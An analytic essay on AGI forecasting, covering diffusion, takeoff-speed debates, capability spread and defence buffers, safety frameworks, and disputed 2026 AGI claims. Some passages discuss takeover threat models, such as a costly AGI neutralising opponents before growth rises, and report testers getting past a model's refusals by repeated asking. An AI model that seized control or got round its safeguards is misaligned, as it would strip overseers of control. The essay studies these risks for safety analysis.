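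*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the same dispute. Those who expect rapid diffusion think highly capable systems could learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve the problems of their own deployment. Those who expect slow diffusion think approval, liability and infrastructure would delay adoption however capable the systems were. A virtual worker would avoid much of the cost of redesigning jobs, but someone would still have to accept liability for its mistakes, and it could not do physical work such as lifting a patient. Davidson, who expected deployment to lag behind capability, guessed that it would take about ten years to go from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%.

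Differences between firms could outweigh differences between AI systems. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) cites a framework from management research in which a better technology in an unprepared organisation achieves less than a worse technology in a prepared one. When many firms can buy access to the same models, differences in the benefits they gain must come largely from the firms themselves.

### Adoption so far

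People have taken up AI quickly, but firms have been slower. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) notes that 40% of American employees said they used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023, and that the internet took about five years to spread as far as AI had in two. AI has the advantage of running on computers and networks people already have. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) found that only a small minority of firms had adopted it. Larger firms and those in information technology and professional services were well ahead of builders, wholesalers and small businesses.

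These findings are compatible, because an employee can use a chatbot without the firm changing anything. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes "secret cyborgs", workers who use AI to get far more done and hide it from their managers. Their firms cannot redesign jobs around AI use they do not know about. The share of workers who use AI is therefore a poor measure of how ready the economy is for a more capable system.

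The speed of adoption also varies with the kind of work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release. In healthcare, systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, training and integration into clinics. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise, computers or money to install AI. A system that only had to transform programming would face much lower barriers to adoption than one that had to transform medicine.

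*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports no aggregate economic effect from AI so far and mixed results on individual tasks. It describes these findings as compatible with both slow integration and the early part of a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend years investing in a new technology before the gains appear. Electricity was transformative, but it produced no measurable productivity gains for decades. Economists who emphasise bottlenecks expect another long wait. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws that conclusion from Jones's essay, in which Jones accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing very rapidly.

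Weak effects on output could mean either that present systems are too limited or that the economy is unprepared for them. Tracking what firms gain from a model after its release would help distinguish these explanations. If firms that kept using the same model got steadily more out of it over several years, the economy must have been limiting its effects, and the capability threshold would be falling as firms adapted. If the gains came only when firms switched to a better model, capability would have been the main limit. Growth statistics mix the two kinds of gain, because developers release new models long before most firms have finished adapting to the old ones.

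## What weaker systems and new defences change beforehand

Long before most firms have adapted to an AI model, it can change who holds power, how much people know about AI and how well they protect their computers. A transformative system would therefore arrive in a world that weaker systems had already changed. The extent of that change would depend on the arrival date, because a later date gives the weaker systems more time to have an effect.

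### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that weaker AI systems would transform the world before full AGI arrives. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so he expected somebody to build a slightly worse AGI first, and he thought it would still be powerful enough to have this effect. If the best AI could make the economy grow by 100% a year, he expected a weaker one to have already raised growth to about 50%, probably years earlier rather than months or decades.

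He thought that if someone had introduced the weaker system into the world of 2018, it would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the power to overrule everybody else. In the later world he expected, rivals would have systems nearly as good, so the same capability would no longer be enough. The capability needed to dominate the world would therefore rise with the date. Meanwhile, the threshold for fast economic growth could fall as firms learned to use AI.

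The objection Christiano took most seriously compares humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzees', yet humans are far better at technology. If a slightly weaker version of AGI were like a chimpanzee, it would be almost useless, and the full version would take the world by surprise. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas developers will try to make every AI system as useful as they can. This is a reason to doubt that AI would make a similar jump, but it doesn't show how useful the slightly weaker version would be. He also conceded that nuclear weapons were a large exception to the usual pattern of gradual improvement.

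Christiano proposed a criterion, recorded by AI Impacts, to make the disagreement testable. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year. The four years must end before the one-year doubling begins, since otherwise any economy that never shrank would pass the test. "Slow" is relative, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the word for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries.

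AI can improve smoothly and still fail this test for slow takeoff, which requires the economy to double over four years before it first starts to double in one. A reply to the post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* supposes that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as people do, and total output goes from two to four times human output. Four years earlier, AI produced 1/81 as much as people, so the economy has grown 1.98-fold since then, just short of doubling. If AI output grew 2.5-fold a year instead, the economy would grow 2.9-fold in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and takeoff would be slow. If AI output grew tenfold a year, the economy would grow only 12.5% in those four years.

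The criterion also depends on timing. The sooner AI can double world output in a year, the less likely it is that weaker systems will have doubled it first. Output is growing by about 3% a year. For a one-year doubling that starts in January 2030 to follow a four-year doubling, output would have to double between January 2026 and January 2030, which would require growth to average about 23% a year from October 2026 onwards. If the one-year doubling started in January 2028, growth would have to average about 63% a year from October 2026 until then.

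Christiano has put the chance of a slow takeoff at about 70%. Kokotajlo put it at about 30% if "slow" is defined intuitively, and about 15% if it is defined by how fast world output doubles. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to a 2008 debate in which Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky that AI would develop gradually, like farming and industry. Yudkowsky later said he mainly expected economic growth of about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. On that view, economic statistics would show no explosive growth beforehand that could serve as a warning.

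### Three orders of events

Total output is a crude measure of how much the world has changed, because different kinds of AI could change it in different ways. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sketches three paths in *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), with the main changes coming in a different order on each.

On one path, a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement. Superintelligent agents then appear in a world much like today's, with roughly the same governments and institutions. Preparing to automate safety research matters most on this path, and preparing for a coordinated slowdown may help. People can leave most other problems until they have superintelligent AI to work on them, provided it is safe.

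In a "turbocharged economy", AI agents take on ever larger tasks and speed up growth and research in many fields before any intelligence explosion. By the time developers can build AGI, people have learned by trial and error how to manage agents of roughly human ability. Society may also be richer and more willing to spend on safety. But it could equally be in turmoil, with mass unemployment, new weapons and a small elite making the important decisions. Forethought therefore recommends working out technical and legal rules for human-level agents, and trying to prevent any group from gaining too much power.

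In the remaining path, "epistemics first", AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, and works more like infrastructure than an independent agent. If this goes well, governments and companies could understand their situation better than anyone can today and agree on plans that would now be unrealistic. But the same systems could also mislead the people who rely on them. Forethought suggests finding ways to measure which of these tools are trustworthy and encouraging people to adopt those.

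The same AGI could be much more dangerous in one of the three worlds than in another because of the AI systems that came before it. In the third world, people might coordinate well enough to catch a misaligned system that would have gone unnoticed in the first. But they might also have handed so much of their judgment to AI that they failed to notice it.

Forethought thinks that preparing only for AGI, on the grounds that it matters most, is an implicit bet on the silent path. The bet could make sense if AGI came too quickly for other technologies to spread, or if so few people were preparing for a sudden arrival that those who did had unusually large influence. Forethought accepts that neglected work can have a large effect, but thinks work on the other paths can too, and doubts that people are well placed to help in a sudden explosion.

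Forethought responds to the argument about speed that today's AI systems already seem close to what several large changes would require, and that technology rarely improves in large jumps. But gradual improvement is not enough to show that weaker systems will bring large changes beforehand. In the earlier example, AI output grew smoothly, tenfold every year, but the economy barely changed until shortly before it doubled. Forethought's argument also depends on earlier systems spreading quickly, and Forethought argues only that this can happen once a technology is good enough.

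People might also choose the order to some extent. Forethought suggests, for example, speeding up tools for coordination if they would help people handle superintelligence later. It adds that only people alive before the early changes can prepare for them, whereas later researchers will have far more AI help in preparing for the later ones. *Which questions can't we punt?* applies the same reasoning to strategic research. It considers the period before capacity for such research reaches 100 times today's level, which it guesses will take about five years, with a range from 1.5 to 15. But nobody knows in what order AI will gain capabilities, and if it becomes good at strategic research late, people will have to deal with many of the other changes without that help.

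### Planning for a world like the present

In what he calls "nearcasting", Karnofsky deliberately assumes that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise similar to today's, and asks what people should do. In his scenario, an imaginary company called Magma expects to be able to build such AI within about a year, using methods like those of current laboratories. It can delay deployment by 6 to 24 months for safety without a competitor overtaking it. By then, AI has many new commercial uses but hasn't caused explosive economic growth.

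He admits that these assumptions imply a faster takeoff than he expects. He makes them because a familiar world is easier to picture in detail, and because people can repeat the exercise every few years and see how their answers change. They are also most accurate if AI arrives early, which is when people would have the least time to prepare. The approach is much less useful if AI arrives late, because it leaves out the changes that would distinguish that world from today's.

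Forethought's *Broad Timelines* compares arrival in 2028 with arrival in 2035. In 2028, the American president, the leading AI companies and the main technologies would probably be the same as now. By 2035, a burst investment bubble might have destroyed today's leading companies, and China might have built a strong chip industry in response to export controls. Double-digit unemployment might have made strict regulation popular. People who had warned about AI might have lost influence after so many years without the effects they described. These changes would affect who controlled a given AI system and what rules they had to follow, even though the system could do the same things in a laboratory test.

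The author's median date is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away, so it would be unwise to rely on a plan that works only in the present world. Hedging against early arrival still makes sense, because people are least prepared for it. The essay recommends giving early dates somewhat more weight than their probability alone would justify, without neglecting work that takes years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students.

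Kokotajlo objects to using economic growth to decide how much time is left. He argues that planning should focus on the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but perhaps through different capabilities and after different delays, so the two events could be years apart.

Kokotajlo's historical comparison is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers dominated the world's oceans and ruled much of the Americas, but world economic growth did not accelerate much until around 1850. Anyone watching for faster growth would have seen it only long after the conquest. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy, and others might well find cases that point the other way.

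He also imagines an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought, which is too expensive to transform the economy, but is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. Economic output then doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year, so Christiano's criterion counts the takeoff as slow, although people have already lost control. Christiano replied that AI products take much less time to develop than earlier technologies. Companies could therefore use a new system to speed up growth in the months or years before they had a substantially better one. If so, growth would speed up sooner than Kokotajlo's argument suggests, though a hostile system might still need less time to take control than the economy needs to speed up.

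### How a dangerous capability spreads

The level of capability at which AI can do serious harm is a different threshold from c*(t), and better defences raise it. A program that can break into most hospitals' computers in one year may fail against nearly all of them a few years later, once the hospitals have fixed the flaws it exploits. But the number of people with access to a dangerous system also tends to grow, so the risk can rise even if the threshold doesn't fall.

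Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that access grows because better chips and algorithms cut the cost of training, so more developers can afford a given level of performance. The paper calls this the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements let a developer with a fixed budget train a better model, which the paper calls the performance effect.

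They follow a "Capability X" through three groups: companies that spend the most on training, firms with moderate budgets, and individuals. Suppose X costs $1 billion to train at first, and the cost falls to a quarter each year, which is roughly the rate if algorithms become three times as efficient every year and chips deliver 30% more computation per dollar. After two years, a firm with about $60 million can train a model with X. After five years the cost is about $1 million, and after ten, about $1,000. Meanwhile, a leading company that still spends $1 billion can, after two years, train a model that would originally have cost $16 billion.

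The leaders may use this advantage for defence, for instance by finding and repairing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues give two reasons why this might fail. First, the leaders lose their advantage once better performance is no longer useful, although they can still run more copies. Second, some fields may favour attackers so strongly that even a much better model can't protect people. For example, a model that predicts protein behaviour extremely well might still not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a worse model.

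The spread can also be much faster than falling training costs would suggest. A developer may publish a model's parameters, or someone may steal them, and then nobody else has to pay for the training.

Suppose each group that has a dangerous system has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it, independently of the others. The annual risk of a catastrophe is about 0.5% with five such groups and about 39% with 500, even though the system is equally capable in both cases. If better defences cut each group's chance to 0.01%, the risk with 500 groups falls to about 5%.

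Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this way of reducing harm "adaptation" in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Adaptation lowers the expected harm from a capability without limiting the capability or how far it spreads. They recommend it alongside controls on what developers build and who gets access, because those controls become less practical as the number of developers grows.

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, proposes using the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability to prepare defences. She calls this period an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. For cyberattacks, they might build new defensive tools with the best AI models and help power companies improve their security. For biological attacks, they might stockpile protective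 equipment, watch for outbreaks and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

Toner opposes trying to keep dangerous AI out of circulation indefinitely. She argues that governments can more easily restrict the most advanced systems of the day, which need enormous computing clusters, than every system above a fixed level of ability. She compares enforcing a fixed level to controlling nuclear weapons if a bomb required less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* likewise argues that nuclear controls were extremely costly, and were workable only because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

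She does favour short delays. Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while, or by predicting dangerous capabilities earlier so that defenders can start sooner. But she thinks the buffer may be too short if AI improves very quickly and several threats appear at once. Her argument also covers only misuse by people. Society has long adapted to dangerous tools, but it has no experience with machines that are more capable than people and might act against them.

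### Whether defenders can use four to seven months

The best measurements of a buffer so far come from cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has compared closed models with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and whose safeguards users can remove. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), it estimated that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

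The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that test particular skills, such as finding flaws in software. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The upper figure comes from simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. One of them takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers this comparison weaker evidence because it used few simulated networks.

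The open models were also cheaper. A long attempt at one of the simulated attacks cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight but performed worse. Safeguards did little to hinder the tests. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but AISI got it to comply by asking a few more times.

These tests may not show how much damage the models could do in practice, because the simulated networks had no active defenders. The measured lag also doesn't predict how soon open models will catch up with later advances. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. If the same lag applied to them, open models would match them between August and November 2026. In June, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source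 AI closes gap with frontier models* that a senior AISI official put the gap at five to seven months. For AI capabilities in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a gap of four to eight months.

Defenders may have less time than the lag between closed and open models suggests. They cannot start preparing until they know about a capability and have access to a model that has it, and attackers may obtain a closed model before an open one catches up. But a developer can give defenders a longer head start by granting them access before it releases a model.

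Suppose defenders take two months to find and fix a set of software flaws, and every two months after that, half of the machines still vulnerable install the fix. If attackers get the capability after ten months, about 6% of the machines are still vulnerable. If they get it after seven months, about 18% are, and if they get it after four months, 50% are. A few months can therefore make a large difference for software that its makers can update remotely.

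A few extra months of buffer make little difference to a water company that has to replace equipment or hire security staff it can't find. If the work takes three years, a buffer of ten months is almost as inadequate as one of four. Defenders would have to start before the dangerous capability appeared, based on a forecast. General measures, such as keeping backups and separating critical machines from the internet, are useful here because defenders can take them without knowing exactly which attack is coming.

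A later arrival is safer only if people use the extra time to strengthen defences. If defenders keep up, the danger threshold rises over time, and a system that would have been catastrophic early on may be manageable later. But if capabilities spread faster than defenders can respond, waiting only gives more people access to the same system.

### Fixed capabilities and added risk in company frameworks

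AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. A company can define its threshold by what a system can do, or by how much more harm people could do with the system than without it. Only the second approach automatically accounts for other AI systems and existing defences.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used both added risk and capability to define its "High" level. In biology, a model reached that level if it gave novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because the baseline is fixed at 2021, the threshold doesn't rise as newer AI models spread. In cybersecurity, one way to reach the level was to automate entire operations against reasonably hardened targets. The capability this requires can rise without any change in the wording, because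 a target that was reasonably hardened in 2025 may be an easy one by the standards of 2030.

Meta's framework of February 2025 relied more directly on added risk. Its highest level applied to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model would not meet that test if attackers could already carry out the same attack with a competitor's model. The capability needed to reach this level could therefore rise whenever a competitor released a powerful system. OpenAI's 2025 framework also allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and say so publicly.

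Judging each model against the latest alternatives can hide a gradual increase in danger. Suppose every new model makes attackers 10% more effective than the last. No single release seems to add much, but after ten releases attackers are about 2.6 times as effective. Comparing every model with the tools of 2021 would reveal the whole increase. Over time, though, that comparison would also credit new models with help that anyone could already get from older ones, so a company might withhold a new model without making anyone safer.

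## Uneven capabilities and the dispute over whether the line has been crossed

OpenAI's framework rates biology and cybersecurity separately because a model can be dangerous in one but not the other. The notation c*(t) treats capability as a single number, which works only if two systems with the same score would have roughly the same effect on the world. If their strengths differ, one might transform the economy while the other barely changed it.

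### One scale or many

Language models that do well on one test usually do well on others, which suggests that their capabilities can be measured on a single scale. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), compared 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between two tests was 0.73, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying abilities behind many scores, they attributed about two-thirds of the variation to one general ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index relies on this pattern. It uses a method published in 2025 by Anson Ho and colleagues, who placed 179 models on one scale using their results on 38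 benchmarks.

Other researchers have found more than one ability, partly because they used different rules for deciding how many to count. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, mentions one analysis that found three and another that found eight. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a creativity factor across 83 models that remains after controlling for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

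Zhu analysed 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks of a public leaderboard. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variation. Models' scores on this factor rose with release date, since newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. Removing the date trend lowered the figure to 59.6%, but with so few models the true reduction could be zero. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, made a similar adjustment for model size on another leaderboard, and the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Some of the agreement between tests therefore comes from comparing small or old models with large or new ones.

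Zhu also withheld one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other 11. For four benchmarks of professional or multi-step work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation. Three factors explained 81%, but they did worse than the average with prediction methods based on decision trees. A single number therefore loses fairly little information when used to rank models.

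But ranking models does not show that their abilities are even. Suppose three models score 20, 50 and 80 on mathematics, and 2, 5 and 8 on judgment. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the variation, yet every model is far worse at judgment. Factor analysis cannot detect this gap because it uses only the variation in scores between models. If every model scored zero on some test, that test would contribute nothing to the analysis, however important the missing skill was.

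*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests for such gaps. It defines AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. The test covers ten domains adapted from human intelligence testing, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. The paper calls this profile "jagged" and recommends publishing the score for each domain along with the total, because a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia.

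Hendrycks and colleagues also describe "capability contortions", in which developers use a model's strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model that can't learn a company's software over several weeks can instead reread all the code at the start of every job. This is expensive, and they think it fails on work that requires days or weeks of accumulated context.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strengths cancel out weaknesses. He combined a range of stricter averages, which lowered GPT-5's score from 58% to 24%. The size of the drop depends on arbitrary choices. One of his averages, the geometric mean, is zero whenever any domain score is zero, so he replaced zeros with a tiny positive number and got 16%. Replacing them with 1% would have given about 39%. A formula cannot determine how much a missing ability matters without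 information about the job and who else could do that part of it.

A forecaster could still use one scale if every future system acquired skills in the same order and proportions. Each score would then correspond to one combination of skill levels, and the threshold would be a single score. But if systems built in 2028 and 2040 acquired skills differently, the score needed for a transformation could differ between those dates, even if the transformation required the same skills.

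### Which profiles are enough

Suppose a job has five steps, all of which must succeed. A "steady" system succeeds 80% of the time on each step. An "uneven" system always succeeds on the first four and always fails on the fifth. Both have an average success rate of 80% per step. The table shows how many jobs they complete, assuming that steps succeed or fail independently and that a person never fails.

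| Who does the work | Steady system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all five steps | 33% | 0% |
| A person does the fifth step | 41% | 100% |
| AI does all five, with up to three attempts at each | 96% | 0% |

The last row assumes that the system can tell when an attempt has succeeded. If it could not check the fifth step, the steady system would complete 77% of jobs.

Now suppose AI must complete at least half the jobs, with or without help, to have the effect in question. Neither system qualifies on its own. Only the uneven system qualifies with a person's help, and only the steady one qualifies with repeated attempts. So no single average separates systems that qualify from systems that don't.

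If c is a list of abilities, the threshold becomes the boundary of a set:

T(t) = all profiles c for which I(c, W(t)) ≥ m

The set T(t) contains every profile that would have a transformative effect in the world at date t. It can change even if AI capabilities stay the same, because it depends on which people and tools are available to fill the gaps. In ten years, firms might have trained many people to do the fifth step, or a specialised program might do it, and the uneven system would then qualify. The set could also shrink if people lost the skill because they no longer practised the rest of the job.

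Needing human help also limits output. If all five steps take equally long, a person who still does the fifth step can complete at most five times as many jobs as before. An uneven system with human help is therefore more likely to meet a modest definition of "transformative" than a demanding one.

### Strong where answers can be checked

Transformative AI that arrived soon would probably resemble today's systems, which are strongest where answers are easy to check. Greenblatt points out in Redwood Research's post on software tasks that checkable answers let developers score a model's attempts automatically during training and help the finished model correct its mistakes. Greenblatt thinks AI does much worse on tasks where developers can check the answer but the model can't, and only somewhat worse again on tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

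He tried his own set-up on two large software projects and judged that AI had done between three and 12 months of useful work on them. On an AI research task that involved improving something already well optimised, it made only between a few days and just over a week of progress. It mostly made small adjustments, because it was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. He thinks this kind of judgment improves more slowly than other abilities because it comes largely from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

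The same model can therefore have very different time horizons. Besides the 20-fold gap between easily checked software tasks and METR's standard set, Greenblatt estimates that the horizon on typical tasks inside AI companies is a half or a third of the horizon on METR's set. A model that completes eight-hour tasks in METR's set half the time would complete month-long easily checked tasks at the same rate, but only three- or four-hour tasks inside a company. For the end of 2026, he expected horizons on easily checked tasks to be years at 50% reliability but only hours or days at 90%.

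Mathematics results from 2026 fit this pattern. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with definite answers, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through typed commands. These percentages are not directly comparable, since each depends on how hard the designers made that test. Terminal-Bench tasks are also checked automatically, so a task can be easy to check and still be hard for AI.

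In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. He released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two Lean organisations certified the proof the next day.

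Even here, a person had filled some of the gaps. *No. 035* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine account in which Alpöge used his expertise to guide Claude through months of repeated work. By contrast, OpenAI obtained most of the 377 results it released in October with a single prompt each. Alpöge wrote, however, that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. In the same month, the commentator Zvi wrote in *AI #196* that AI was still remarkably bad at writing.

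Software, like people, can fill some gaps in a model's abilities. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's score depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write, and its best score was 62.7%. With a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, it scored 99.9%. When Astra used little reasoning effort, it scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the other.

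The standard harness therefore measured, in large part, how well Astra kept track of its own work. ARC Prize considers that a fair requirement because it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, and the shared harness allows fair comparisons between companies. The higher score is more relevant for predicting Astra's effect on the world, since OpenAI can include the same memory features in its products. The features don't give Astra lasting memory, though. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* points out that Astra loses whatever it learns in a session when the session ends.

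Long research projects are a harder test, because much of the work is choosing what to do next. In September 2026, the trade publication R&D World described an experiment in which AI agents worked for six days on research projects with budgets of $3,000. The agents could review the literature, write code and run experiments, but they repeatedly pursued weak hypotheses and struggled to use reviewers' comments. Their papers were scored "reject" and "strong reject". Greenblatt expected that 15 minutes of human advice a day would help the AI a lot on a long software project, because it often made mistakes that were obvious to someone who barely knew the project.

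An early transformative system might thus depend on people for judgment, so how much it could do would be limited by how many capable supervisors there were and how quickly they could work. If AI arrived later, developers would have had more time to close the gaps, and it would depend less on who was available to help. The date also matters partly as evidence. If AI transformed the world by 2028, that would suggest either that good judgment mattered less than Greenblatt thought or that developers had found a quick way to improve AI's judgment.

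The gaps might also close quickly. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (Greenblatt, 2025) sketches how Anthropic's forecast could come true. In this scenario, AI systems do so much of the engineering by late 2026 that they help fix the remaining gaps in their own abilities, and full automation of AI research follows about two months later. Capabilities would then be uneven only briefly, which would leave little time for the unevenness to affect how AI changed the economy. Greenblatt gave the whole forecast only a 6% chance.

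### The claims of September and November 2026

Claims that AGI exists predate Astra. A February 2026 article in Nature argued that the best AI systems already qualified as AGI. The claims attracted more attention in September, when Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* quotes him as suggesting that people might one day date the creation of AGI to Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived".

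The AGI Society noted that neither of them named a definition or a test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", while also suggesting that it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, doubted that Astra matched all human cognitive abilities. He was very confident that someone could find something trivial that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. He agreed with Altman that the term AGI was for marketing, but added that OpenAI needed to "achieve" it to keep raising money.

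Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to OpenAI's own standard, much as Kapoor and Narayanan had. She pointed out that what counts as economically valuable work depends on wages, regulation, institutions and what a society chooses to reward. She concluded that no definition was stable enough to support the claim about Astra.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours, complaining that Huang had given no evidence and no definition. Marcus referred to ten varied tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed before Astra existed. They had agreed that doing at least eight would be strong evidence of a system's generality.

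Forrester, a consultancy, took the opposite side and judged that AGI had arrived but was "barely competent". It had published its criteria in August 2025, defining AGI as software that can pursue goals across domains by learning new skills, working with people and machines, and building its own tools. Forrester judged that Astra could clearly build tools, could learn only within a session, and was weakest at collaboration. The first of Forrester's four stages requires only that a system be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. That is a low standard for something called "general", and a system could meet it without coming close to transforming the economy.

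After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he did not say which model he meant. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Musk and LeCun could agree on every fact about these systems and still disagree about whether to call them superintelligent. LeCun's standard includes physical skills, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude them from their definition of AGI.

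### Moved goalposts and weak tests

Forrester accuses critics of raising the standard whenever AI meets it. In the related "AI effect", people tend to stop regarding a skill as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the criteria for AGI keep shifting in this way.

But sometimes people revise a standard because they have learned that a test measured less than they supposed. Chess, for example, once seemed a good test of general intelligence because a person who plays brilliantly can usually also read, plan a holiday and learn a new game. IBM's Deep Blue could do none of these things when it beat the world champion in 1997, so its victory was evidence that a machine could play superb chess without general intelligence. If Deep Blue had been able to do everything else a chess player can, and critics had then demanded that it write poetry, they would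 have been moving the goalposts.

This suggests that we can tell the cases apart by checking whether the critic said in advance that passing the test would be enough, or whether the system has the further abilities that passing was supposed to indicate.

ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, consistent with what it had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3, that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It also acknowledged that it had wrongly expected AI to keep needing more moves than people to learn a new game. With the better harness, Astra used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize attributes the remaining doubt about whether Astra is AGI to the test, whose games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

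Marcus's case is less clear. Forrester objects that Marcus helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but then appealed to his ten tasks, some of which Forrester thinks would require superintelligence. Both standards predate Astra, so he did not invent a harder one after seeing its results. Still, a critic with two standards can choose whichever one a system fails. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues requires a system to match a well-educated adult across the whole cognitive profile, and the systems tested in 2025 failed it. The scores Hendrycks and colleagues published stop at GPT-5, so they don't show whether Astra would pass.

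The Riemann hypothesis had special status because Bostrom had used it in a well-known story about a dangerous superintelligence. After the proof, Yudkowsky said that people had named this result in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Anyone who had agreed beforehand should now take the danger more seriously or explain what they have learned since. A plausible explanation is that they had expected a system that could prove the hypothesis to be good at almost everything else, and this now looks doubtful.

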